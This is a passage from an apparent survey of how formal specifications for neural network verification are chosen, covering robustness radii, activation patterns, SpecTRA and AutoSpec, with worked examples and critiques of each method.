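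Training for robustness made this kind of error more common. On the images that people had relabelled at a radius of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained against attacks of that size never did. There were only about 20 such images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same trend when they trained a series of networks for radii from 0 to 0.4. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one on these images, although the images had changed by much more than that.

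The test set doesn't reveal the problem because it contains no half-altered digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network can rely on features that happen to work for MNIST. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 in this collection and hardly changes when the image is altered slightly, but people don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the errors, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

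### Which radii are too large?

For an image $x$ with label $y$, Tramèr and colleagues define $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change after which people see another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\,\|\Delta\| : \text{people give } x+\Delta \text{ a label other than } y\,\}.$$

Images that people cannot label don't count. A region with a radius of $\varepsilon^*(x)$ or more requires a wrong answer. A smaller region is a fair requirement, but it leaves out larger harmless changes, such as a slight shift of the whole digit. The safe radius also varies from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs are, which makes it hard to justify a single radius for a whole data set.

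A better distance would help, but finding one is as hard as the original classification task, and runs into the same difficulty that prevents people from defining a stop sign in pixels. Suppose that, under some distance, every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Then one stored example per class is enough to classify every image, because the nearest stored example always has the right label. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives such a distance, which is 0 between images of the same class and 1 otherwise. Tramèr and colleagues use this argument to show that a distance matching human judgement would solve the classification problem.

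The human study used radii of 0.3 and 0.4, six to eight times the 2021 competition's largest radius of 0.05, so it doesn't show that regions of radius 0.05 contain wrongly labelled digits. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues cite other work in which a pattern of size 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Verification benchmarks mostly stop at 8/255, half the smaller of those two sizes. At the radii used in these benchmarks and the competition, the necessary-condition defence is still plausible, though nobody has proved that the labels hold.

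The centre of a region can be mislabelled too. Geng and colleagues show several MNIST test images whose official label looks wrong to a person, such as one labelled 7 that looks like a 1. A region around such an image requires the wrong answer at every radius, including zero.

### How far apart the classes lie

The best evidence in favour of the usual radii comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They wanted to know whether a network must give up accuracy to become robust, as other researchers had argued. It would have to if images of different classes lay very close together, so they searched four data sets for the two closest training images with different labels, measured in L-infinity distance. The data sets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from some of ImageNet's classes).

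| Data set | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Every usual radius is less than half the smallest distance between training images with different labels, so their regions don't overlap and one network can satisfy all the specifications at once. The exceptions, which the figure in the table leaves out, are a few duplicates and very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. SVHN, for example, contains the same picture twice with different labels, so no network can satisfy both specifications at any radius.

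Yang and colleagues also describe a classifier that satisfies the regions. It gives each input the label of the nearest class. If the smallest distance between classes is $2r$, an input less than $r$ from an example is more than $2r-r=r$ from every other class, so it gets the example's label. A classifier can therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust on this data. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy in practice to current training methods.

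The measurement shows that the specifications don't contradict each other, but not that they are right, because we can't tell from the distance between two examples where people draw the line between their classes. Suppose each image is a single pixel, and the data set has one example of class A at brightness 0.1 and one of class B at 0.9. Half the distance between them is 0.4, so regions of radius 0.35, which cover 0 to 0.45 and 0.55 to 1, do not overlap. But if people see class B from 0.4 upwards, the first region requires the wrong label between 0.4 and 0.45.

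MNIST has the same problem at a radius of 0.3. Regions of that size around the training images don't contradict each other, because 0.3 is below 0.369, half the distance between classes. Yet people relabelled a fifth to a quarter of the images altered by up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the changes of 25/255 (0.098) that misled people are also below half the distance between classes. At 0.4, the radius of the certified MNIST network, the specifications would contradict each other, since at least two training images with different labels are less than 0.8 apart.

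MNIST leaves so much space between its classes partly because its creators centred and cleaned the digits. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large collection made this way might contain none of their altered images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern the collected images and may not hold for every image that could occur. They also warn that tidy benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

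### Mistakes that matter to a car

Seshia and colleagues objected that even a region with the right label throughout may test for something unimportant to the whole system. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) develops this objection for automatic emergency braking. It models a system in which a camera network recognises obstacles, a controller decides when to brake, and the car must always stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle ahead.

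A robustness region treats a missed obstacle the same way whenever it happens, but how much the miss matters depends on its timing. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs 25 metres to stop. If the network misses a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead in one picture, the system has more than three seconds to detect it in a later one. If the vehicle is 28 metres ahead, the car has to start braking within three metres, or 0.15 seconds.

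To find the errors that matter, Dreossi and colleagues analyse the system in four steps:

1. Assume that the network is always right, and work out in which situations the car keeps its distance.
2. Assume that it is always wrong, and do the same.
3. Take the situations that are safe under the first assumption but not under the second, since only there can the network's answer decide the outcome.
4. Search for misclassified pictures in those situations, and check whether each error really leads to a violation.

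They applied this to Inception-v3, a photograph classifier. Their program generated pictures of a road while varying the brightness and another vehicle's distance and sideways position. The network misclassified several of the pictures. In one, the other vehicle was too far away to be a hazard. In another, it was driving slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough that the error could have led to a breach of the 2-metre rule.

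This method needs a model of the car and its surroundings. Because it samples pictures, it can find dangerous errors but cannot prove that there are none. Dreossi and colleagues still consider arbitrary pixel changes worth studying for security. An attacker who can alter the camera's pictures would choose the moment when a mistake does the most harm. The paper's case for starting from the braking requirement is much stronger for a system without an attacker.

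The search also changed the scene instead of the pixels directly, for example by moving a vehicle a metre along the road. Small L-infinity balls leave out such changes. A natural solution is to define the region over properties of the scene or a generator's inputs, as Wu and colleagues did for fog and blur. A verifier can then check every vehicle position within some range, provided it can handle the program that renders the images.

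As with Wu and colleagues' generator, the proof then covers only the pictures that the program can draw, and a real photograph of the same scene will differ slightly from them. One could combine the two kinds of region by also requiring the right label for every image within a small pixel distance of each drawn picture. Somebody would still have to show that photographs from real cameras, roads and weather fall within that distance of the drawn pictures.

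### A second network as the precondition

Xie and colleagues avoid distances altogether and let another network decide which inputs the specification covers. For the car that must slow down at stop signs, they train a separate network $g$ to detect the signs. The specification for the driving network $f$ is then

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \text{if } g(x)=\text{yes},\ \text{then } f(x)=\text{decelerate}.$$

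They call such specifications neuro-symbolic because they combine a learned network with a logical formula. The verifier treats both networks as one set of constraints and searches for an image on which $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ outputs anything other than "decelerate". The specification covers every possible image, so it doesn't depend on reference photographs or a radius.

It does depend on $g$. If $g$ fails to detect a real stop sign, the specification does not apply to that image, so a proof guarantees nothing about what the car will do. If $g$ detects a sign in random noise, the specification requires the car to brake for noise, and the verifier may return that image as a counterexample. Missed signs are the more dangerous error because they make the proof easier without anyone noticing. If $g$ never detected a sign, every driving network would satisfy the specification.

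A successful proof means that $f$ can miss only stop signs that $g$ also misses. If $g$ misses 2% of the signs on real roads, $f$ misses at most 2%. But a tester who can measure how often $g$ misses signs can usually measure the same for $f$ directly, without a verifier. The proof is useful when there is better reason to trust $g$ than $f$. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. There might be better reason to trust these networks if the organization supplying them had tested them on far more data than a manufacturer has.

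The two networks may also make the same mistakes. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training $g$ on different data, preferably with a different architecture and different training settings. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because adversarial examples can carry over to networks trained on different data. If an altered stop sign misleads both $f$ and $g$, the case does not violate the specification.

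A second network can also exclude meaningless inputs from verification. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for images unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues restrict a specification to images that an autoencoder reproduces to within a chosen error. The user has to trust that the autoencoder reproduces all realistic images well and unrealistic ones badly. The permitted error is another number that somebody must choose, and Xie and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.14.

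Xie and colleagues used very small networks in their experiments. For digits, the classifier and the detector for one digit each had three hidden layers of ten neurons. The verifier found an image on which the two networks disagreed in all cases but one, where it ran out of time. For traffic signs, they shrank the pictures to 16 by 16 pixels and used a classifier with three layers of 12 neurons and a detector with three layers of five. The verifier proved agreement in every case, which they attribute to the low resolution. With the autoencoder, it found counterexamples for both data sets. They had not trained any of the classifiers to satisfy these specifications.

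A detector good enough to define a stop sign would probably have to be large, which is a particular problem for this approach because the verifier has to analyse the detector together with the network under test. If such a detector existed and ran fast enough, the manufacturer could also install it in the car.

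## Can regions be derived automatically?

Researchers have tried to derive regions from trained networks, from older algorithms that did the same job, and from labelled data. Each method needs a source for both the region and its required output, and some sources are more trustworthy than others.

### Searching for the size and shape

A modest first step is to keep the reference input and let a verifier find the largest safe radius. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does this with a binary search, which narrows the radius down to any chosen precision. For example, the search can start between 0 and 1 for the toy network that scores A as $\max(0,x_1+x_2)+0.1$ and B as $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, with the reference input (1, 0.5). The verifier proves the region safe at 0.5, finds counterexamples at 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625, and proves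 it safe at 0.53125. These five queries place the radius between 0.53125 and 0.5625, and its true value is 0.55.

Successive queries repeat much of their work. If the verifier has shown that no counterexample within 0.75 has the first unit on and the second off, the same is true within 0.5625, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. Elsaleh and colleagues made the verifier Marabou store such combinations and skip them in later queries. It then found the radius to within 0.001 for 185 of 1,000 MNIST images, compared with 160 before, and the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds. It still ran out of time on more than four-fifths of the images. The radius is also only a measurement and cannot serve as the requirement.

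A program can also use a verifier to choose the shape of a region. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) fix $\varepsilon$ by hand and use a program to select which pixels may vary. The basic procedure goes through the pixels in some order. It lets each new pixel vary by up to $\varepsilon$, along with those already accepted, and accepts it if the verifier proves that the class stays the same. In the toy network with $\varepsilon=0.6$, it would accept $x_1$ and reject $x_2$, because (1, −0.1) is a counterexample. The region is then the line segment where $x_1$ runs from 0.4 to 1.6 and $x_2$ stays at 0.5.

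The goal is to explain a prediction by showing which pixels it depends on. The basic procedure treats a pixel left undecided by a timeout like one with a counterexample, so the explanation mixes the two. For one MNIST digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLU units, the resulting explanation covered a large part of the image. De Palma and colleagues therefore list undecided pixels separately.

### Learning a condition from examples

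*DeepSafe* (Gopinath et al., 2017) derives both the location and the size of a region from data. It clusters inputs by L2 distance, and each cluster becomes a candidate region in which the network should assign a single label. Reluplex then checks the region against one other label at a time. If it proves that no input in the region receives that label, the region is a "targeted safe region", though it may still contain counterexamples for other labels. If Reluplex finds a counterexample, DeepSafe can reduce the radius. One region may cover many examples, but the method relies on distance between inputs, which is a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing.

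Gopinath, Converse and colleagues defined regions in terms of neurons rather than inputs in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Their tool, Prophecy, runs a network on many inputs. For each input, it records which neurons in a chosen layer are on and whether the output meets a chosen postcondition, such as "the prediction is 7". It then trains a decision tree to predict from the neurons whether the postcondition is met. Each path through the tree gives a rule, for example that neurons 3 and 12 are on and neuron 40 is off. A verifier then checks in one query whether the output meets the postcondition for every input that satisfies the rule. If the check fails, the tool can make the rule stricter or add the counterexample to the data and train a new tree. *Prophecy* (2025) describes the tool's applications and a first investigation of models that process both images and text.

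People can state some conditions in words but not in pixels. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied an Audi network that reads camera images and outputs the next point for a car to drive to. The network should never output a point far to the left when the road bends to the right. They trained a small extra network, called a characteriser, to detect such bends from the values of neurons close to the driving network's output. A verifier then searched for values of these neurons at which the characteriser detects a right bend and the driving network outputs a point far to the left. The verifier had to analyse only the last few layers, regardless of image size.

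Without limits on those neuron values, the verifier would also check combinations that no road image produces. Cheng and colleagues took the limits from the values they saw on the training images. The proof holds only within these limits, so a monitor in the car has to raise a warning when a neuron's value falls outside them. They proved some properties, including the one about the far left, but could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend.

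The proof also assumes that the characteriser recognises every such bend. If it doesn't, Cheng and colleagues put the guarantee at $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the characteriser misses it. This figure can be misleadingly high if few images show a bend. For example, if 5% of images show a bend to the right and the characteriser misses one in five of them, $\gamma$ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%, but the proof doesn't cover 20% of the bends.

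Xie and colleagues later used a completely separate detector. A characteriser is much easier to verify, but it shares its early layers with the network under test, so an error there can affect both. Characterisers for vehicles in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the last layers discarding information that the output doesn't depend on.

### Activation patterns

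Geng and colleagues use a neural activation pattern, or NAP, instead of a reference input. A NAP consists of two lists of neurons, $A$ and $D$. An input follows the pattern if it turns on every neuron in $A$ and turns off every neuron in $D$. All other neurons can be on or off. The precondition is the set of all inputs that follow the pattern.

In the toy network, the pattern "second unit off" covers every input with $x_1\le x_2$. On this half of the plane, B scores 0 and A scores at least 0.1, so the network always predicts A. The region has no centre or radius. The pattern "both units on" is unsafe because it includes both the reference input (1, 0.5), which the network assigns to A, and (1, −0.1), which it assigns to B.

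To mine a pattern for a digit, a program runs the network on all training images of that digit and computes, for each neuron $k$, the share $s_k$ of images that turn it on. Then

$$A=\{k: s_k\ge\delta\},\qquad D=\{k: s_k\le 1-\delta\}.$$

With a relaxation factor of $\delta=0.99$, a neuron that is on for 99.4% of the images goes into $A$, one that is on for 0.3% goes into $D$, and one that is on for 60% goes into neither. At $\delta=1$, the pattern contains only neurons that are on for every training image of the digit or off for every one. Lowering $\delta$ adds neurons to the pattern, which shrinks the region.

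Geng and colleagues define a $\delta$-relaxed pattern as one that at least a share $\delta$ of the images follow. Their algorithm only approximates this definition, because it applies $\delta$ to each neuron separately. Different images may break the pattern at different neurons, so when $\delta$ is 99%, far fewer than 99% of the images may follow the whole pattern. Their counts for the ten digits add up to the following totals for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

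| $\delta$ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

In their main result, Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that a network with four layers of 256 neurons assigns the label 1 to every input that follows the digit-1 pattern at $\delta=0.99$. The proof covers all such inputs in the input space, however far they are from any training example. The pattern helps make the proof feasible because the verifier doesn't have to split on neurons whose states the pattern fixes.

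This pattern holds for 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 84%. The paper's abstract gives the figure as 84% of MNIST, but the share over all ten digits is 78%. The paper reports the proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1, so the region it proved safe contains 959 of the 10,000 test images. That is still a large advance on neighbourhoods of training images, which contained no test images.

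Geng and colleagues also checked whether one input could follow the patterns of two different digits. They could construct such an input for any pair at $\delta=1$, but proved that none exists at $\delta=0.99$. For some pairs the proof needs no verifier, because one pattern requires a neuron to be on and the other requires it to be off.

A pattern can also be combined with an ordinary robustness region, so that the precondition covers only nearby inputs that follow the pattern. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST regions from the 2021 competition that were known to contain counterexamples. After adding the patterns at $\delta=0.99$, they proved all seven safe at a radius of 0.05 and six safe at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with $\delta=0.9$, they proved three of seven such regions safe at a radius of 0.12, but each proof ruled out misclassification as only one other class.

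These proofs do not make the network more robust. It still misclassifies the counterexamples, but the new specification excludes them because they don't follow the pattern. The proofs help in practice only if the system checks at run time whether each image follows a pattern and does something safe if it doesn't. At $\delta=0.99$, it would have to take that safe action for more than a fifth of ordinary test digits.

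### Patterns with fewer neurons

Many neurons in a mined pattern are unnecessary for the proof. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for a minimal pattern, one from which no neuron can be removed without making the proof fail. Removing a neuron enlarges the region, so more images follow the pattern.

The basic algorithm, Coarsen, starts with the mined pattern and removes one neuron at a time. It calls the verifier after each removal and puts the neuron back if the proof fails, so it needs one call per neuron. A second algorithm, StochCoarsen, removes random groups of neurons and needs far fewer calls. The third, OptAdvPrune, starts from adversarial examples. It keeps the neurons whose state differs from the pattern in at least one adversarial example, since these neurons exclude such examples, and calls the verifier only at the end.

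The table gives the results for three digits, on the same kind of network and with $\delta=0.99$.

| Method | Neurons in the pattern (digits 0, 1, 4) | Verifier calls | Test images that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern | 751, 745, 712 | 1, 1, 1 | 71.5%, 70.1%, 75.2% |
| Coarsen | 480, 491, 506 | 751, 745, 712 | 98.8%, 98.6%, 97.5% |
| StochCoarsen | 532, 559, 562 | 33, 27, 25 | 93.0%, 93.7%, 93.6% |
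| OptAdvPrune | 618, 630, 699 | 15, 18, 21 | 81.3%, 85.5%, 84.1% |

The first row does not match the earlier paper, in which 84% of the 1s followed the mined pattern, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable. The improvement within the table is still large. For digit 1, raising $\delta$ to 1 also gives a pattern that 99% of test images follow, but Geng and colleagues found counterexamples to that pattern in 2022. Coarsen reaches almost the same coverage with a pattern it can prove, because it chooses neurons by their effect on the proof rather than by how consistently they behave.

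Geng and colleagues also estimate that the minimal patterns' regions are up to $10^9$ times larger in volume. But an MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so making each side of a box only 2.7% longer increases its volume by that factor. The share of new images inside the region is a better measure.

In a two-dimensional slice of the ACAS Xu input space, for one previous advisory and a head-on encounter, the inputs that receive the advisory "weak left" form an irregular area. Safe boxes around three reference inputs cover 4.2% of it. A pattern mined from all the inputs in the area covers 26.4%, and a coarsened pattern covers 32.4%.

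For VGG-19, a large photograph classifier, no verifier could check the patterns. Geng and colleagues instead generated 100 adversarial examples for each selected image and found that none followed the pattern of the original image's class. This test is not a proof, and it gives little evidence about whether an attacker who knows the pattern could find a misclassified image that follows it.

### The circularity objection

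A pattern mined from a network describes what the network does, which may differ from what it should do. Suppose a network recognises an 8 mainly by the number of bright pixels. Images of an 8 then activate the neurons that respond to many bright pixels, and those neurons become part of the pattern. The verifier may well correctly prove that every image following the pattern gets the label 8, even though some of those images are bright smudges that no person would read as a digit.

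The method isn't entirely circular, because people chose the labels that determine which training images are used for each pattern. But the labels only group those images. Whether any other input belongs to a group depends on the network's own neurons. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits so that people labelled them differently while a robust network's output stayed the same. Images like these could follow the wrong pattern.

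Retraining causes a related problem, because the new network has different neurons and needs a different pattern. This means nobody can use one pattern to decide which of two networks is better, or write it into a contract before the network exists. Jin and colleagues criticise activation patterns for this dependence on the architecture and for scaling poorly to larger models.

New labelled images provide an independent check. At $\delta=0.99$, 7,815 test images followed the pattern of their own digit and 24 followed that of another. Using the patterns to identify the digits would therefore have given the wrong answer for 0.3% of these images, although some of the 24 may be mislabelled. This is good evidence that the patterns pick out recognisable digits, but it rests on an ordinary test-set error rate, and the formal proof does not strengthen it.

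### Regions from trusted algorithms

Chaudhary and colleagues use the older algorithms for video streaming and congestion control as references for the right behaviour. Their tool, SpecTRA, turns the references' recorded decisions into boxes of inputs with permitted outputs. For the streaming network Pensieve, the references are a buffer-based algorithm and model predictive control. For the congestion-control network Aurora, they are BBR and Cubic, which are built into operating systems.

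The reference algorithms need not agree. An input is useful for a specification if there is at least one possible output that none of them picks. For example, if one algorithm picks 300 kilobits per second and the other 750, the network may choose either, but none of the four higher rates.

Chaudhary and colleagues state the search for boxes as an optimisation problem. Let $\Psi$ be a set of specifications, and let each specification $S$ in it have a box with limits $l_{i,S}$ and $r_{i,S}$ on input $i$. The aim is to solve

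$$\min_{\Psi}\ \sum_{S\in\Psi}\prod_i\,(r_{i,S}-l_{i,S})$$

subject to

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\Psi)\ge\tau_{cov},\qquad \mathrm{Rep}(S)\ge\tau_{rep},\qquad \eta_S\le\tau_{max}\quad\text{for every } S\in\Psi.$$

$\mathrm{Cov}(\Psi)$ is the share of useful inputs that lie in at least one box, $\mathrm{Rep}(S)$ is the share that lie in the box of $S$, and $\eta_S$ is the number of outputs that $S$ permits. The user sets the three thresholds. A box also contains inputs for which nobody has recorded a decision, and minimising the volume reduces their number. Without the coverage condition, the best solution would be to have no boxes.

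SpecTRA solves the problem approximately:

1. It divides the range of each input into equal parts, which cuts the input space into cells.
2. It keeps the cells that contain enough recorded decisions from every reference.
3. It collects the outputs chosen in each cell and discards the cell if they include every possible output.
4. It groups nearby cells with a clustering algorithm and draws the tightest box around each group.

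Chaudhary and colleagues compare these cells to the robustness regions that Seshia and colleagues described in 2018. Several recorded decisions determine a cell's permitted outputs, rather than one labelled example as in a robustness region.

SpecTRA produced 30 specifications for Pensieve in under 30 seconds. One permits only the two lowest resolutions when 4 to 5 seconds of video are waiting to play and the last three downloads took between 2.8 and 9.2 seconds, with separate limits for each download. Another forbids the lowest resolution when 10.9 to 12.3 seconds of video are waiting, even if some recent downloads took longer than the four seconds a chunk plays for. The corresponding hand-written rule covers only downloads of under four seconds. The limits are grid lines about 1.3 seconds apart, so they are less precise than they look.

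Chaudhary and colleagues evaluated the specifications with two measures. Support is the share of recorded decisions whose inputs lie in at least one box, and confidence is the share of those decisions that the specifications permit. The table gives both measures on new network traces, for these specifications and for the hand-written rules of Eliyahu and colleagues. Those rules are about sequences of decisions, so Chaudhary and colleagues had to convert them into rules about single decisions.

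| Decisions by | SpecTRA: support | SpecTRA: confidence | Hand-written: support | Hand-written: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer-based algorithm | 96% | 100% | 1% | 99% |
| Model predictive control | 59% | 87% | 7% | 84% |
| Pensieve (medium) | 26% | 97% | 13% | 91% |
| BBR | 74% | 81% | 1% | 38% |
| Cubic | 79% | 79% | 7% | 42% |
| Original Aurora | 99% | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The boxes cover far more of the references' decisions than the hand-written rules do. They cover only a quarter of Pensieve's decisions, probably because its choices lead to different buffer sizes and download times than the references' do. Model predictive control violates the specifications in 13% of the cases they cover, even though SpecTRA derived them partly from its decisions. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore call the specifications guidance rather than strict requirements. A network that had to imitate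 the older algorithms in every case could not improve on them.

For the small, medium and large versions of Pensieve, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 5, 2 and 1 of the 30 specifications and found counterexamples to 20, 22 and 28. In one violation that an attack found, only one chunk of video was buffered and the previous download had been slow, yet the large network chose the highest resolution, where the buffer-based algorithm would have chosen the lowest. This error is convincing, but other counterexamples may be less realistic, because the specifications limit only four of Pensieve's input values and the verifier could combine the rest freely within their observed ranges.

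The result for Aurora is much weaker. SpecTRA produced a single box that covers nearly everything Aurora encounters, and its only requirement is that the sending rate change. BBR and Cubic themselves leave the rate unchanged in about a fifth of the cases inside the box. Aurora's perfect confidence means little, since its output is a real number and is hardly ever exactly zero.

No useful version of Aurora could satisfy this specification in exact arithmetic. Its output is a continuous function of its inputs, so if it raises the rate at one point of the box and lowers it at another, it must leave the rate unchanged somewhere on the line between them. It could satisfy the specification only by always raising the rate or always lowering it, even though the box contains both good and bad connections. α,β-CROWN timed out on all three versions of Aurora. This failure doesn't rule out learning from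 trusted algorithms, but the specification was useless because it reduced a continuous output to "up", "down" and "unchanged".

### Regions from labelled data

AutoSpec, the tool of Jin and colleagues, derives regions by training a decision tree on labelled data, without a trained network or an older algorithm. Each branching point compares one input with a threshold, so the path to a leaf bounds some of the inputs, which defines a box. For example, the path "$x_1\le0.5$, then $x_2>0.3$" leads to the box where both conditions hold. The postcondition is the most common label among the training examples in the box or, for numerical outputs, the range within one standard deviation of the mean output there.

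Jin and colleagues score a set of specifications on data they held back. Let $R$ be the number of examples that lie in a box and have a permitted output, $W$ the number that lie in a box and have a forbidden one, and $U$ the number that lie in no box. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{R}{R+W},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{R}{R+U},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

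The table compares the F1 scores of AutoSpec and two simpler ways of making boxes. One divides every input's range into ten equal parts, and the other draws a box around each cluster of examples without using the labels.

| Task | Inputs | Hand-written | Grid | Clusters | AutoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a spiral | 2 | – | 96.85% | 90.36% | 99.63% |
| Predicting network throughput | 4 | 54.22% | 87.19% | 82.05% | 83.63% |
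| Detecting network intrusions | 78 | – | timed out | 93.71% | 99.98% |
| Recognising a radio beam | 4,096 | – | timed out | 16.65% | 60.36% |

The grid fails on the last two tasks because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, reaching $10^{78}$ for 78 inputs. But it beats AutoSpec on the throughput task. This is also the only task for which people wrote specifications, based on the idea that a rising, falling or steady series will continue. AutoSpec's F1 score is 29 points higher than theirs because its boxes cover nearly all the data, while the hand-written specifications cover less than half. Where the hand-written specifications apply, they are right more often, with a precision of 89.6% against AutoSpec's 71.9%.

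AutoSpec gets almost perfect recall on every task because the leaves of a decision tree cover the whole input space. In classification, each leaf also assigns one label to its box, so the leaves together form a complete classifier. Verifying a network against all of them means checking whether it agrees with the tree everywhere. On the beam task, the tree labelled 19,450 test examples correctly and 25,550 incorrectly, and a network that satisfied every specification would make the same mistakes.

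For low-dimensional tasks, the comparison can still reveal real faults. Jin and colleagues trained a tiny network to predict throughput from its last four values and checked the network against the specifications. In one counterexample, the four values rose steadily, but the network predicted a large fall. A person can see from the four numbers that this prediction is odd.

### AutoSpec's accuracy guarantee

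Jin and colleagues also attach a statistical guarantee to each specification. They count an error when an example lies in the box and has a forbidden output, and define accuracy as one minus the error rate over all $N$ training examples. Writing $\hat\alpha$ for the measured accuracy and $\alpha$ for the true one, they state that with probability at least $1-p$,

$$\alpha\ \ge\ \hat\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/p)}{2N}}.$$

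With $N=50{,}000$ and $p=0.05$, the square root is about 0.0055. A measured accuracy of 97% would then guarantee at least 96.45%.

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to a specification chosen before the data is seen. AutoSpec instead chooses the boxes and labels to fit the training examples, then measures their accuracy on those same examples. The measured error rate is therefore likely to be too low, and the stated probability doesn't follow. Measuring $\hat\alpha$ on separate data would fix this.

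The definition of accuracy is a more serious problem, because every example outside the box counts as correct. A box that contains 0.1% of the data and mislabels all of it still has an accuracy of 99.9%. In general, a box containing a share $m$ of the data has an accuracy of at least $1-m$. In the example above, the guarantee is therefore certain to hold whenever $m$ is below 0.0055, whatever label the box has.

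This explains why 100% of AutoSpec's specifications passed Jin and colleagues' test of the guarantee on the beam task, although more than half of the examples had a forbidden output. They drew 100 random subsets of the held-back data and checked how often each specification reached its guaranteed accuracy. They treat the high pass rates as evidence that the guarantees are reliable, but a tree with many small leaves would pass with almost any labels.

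A more useful guarantee would count only the examples inside the box, so its strength would depend on how many there are. With 1,000 separate test examples in a box, the formula subtracts 3.9 percentage points from the measured accuracy, and with 100 it subtracts 12.2. A box with 100 examples, all correct, would get a guarantee of about 88%, and a box with only a handful would get almost none.

### What people still have to decide

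The methods differ most in where the required output comes from, and in whether someone could write the specification before the network exists.

| Method | Source of the required output | Choices left to people | Independent of the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius search | Label or prediction at the reference input | Reference input, distance | No |
| DeepSafe | Labels of a cluster | Distance, clustering method | Partly, since counterexamples shrink the region |
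| Characterisers | A rule stated by a person | The rule, the labelled images | No |
| Activation patterns | Training labels, extended by the network's neurons | $\delta$, the training data | No |
| SpecTRA | Decisions of older algorithms | Algorithms, inputs, grid, thresholds | Yes |
| AutoSpec | Labels in the data | Data, size of the tree | Yes |

Independence matters because a specification has to be able to reject a network. SpecTRA's boxes can do so for reasons an engineer might accept, as with the nearly empty video buffer, but they still rely on the judgement of the people who designed and tested the older algorithms. Jin and colleagues point out that SpecTRA can't be used for a new task that has no such algorithms. AutoSpec works for any labelled data, but its boxes are only as good as a decision tree, and people use neural networks mainly for tasks where decision trees do badly.

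Whichever method is used, someone still has to check the result. This is feasible for video streaming, where a person can read a box with four inputs and object to it. But nobody can tell by reading whether a list of 491 neurons defines the digit 1, or whether limits on 4,096 signal values describe a radio beam, so people have to use labelled test examples instead.
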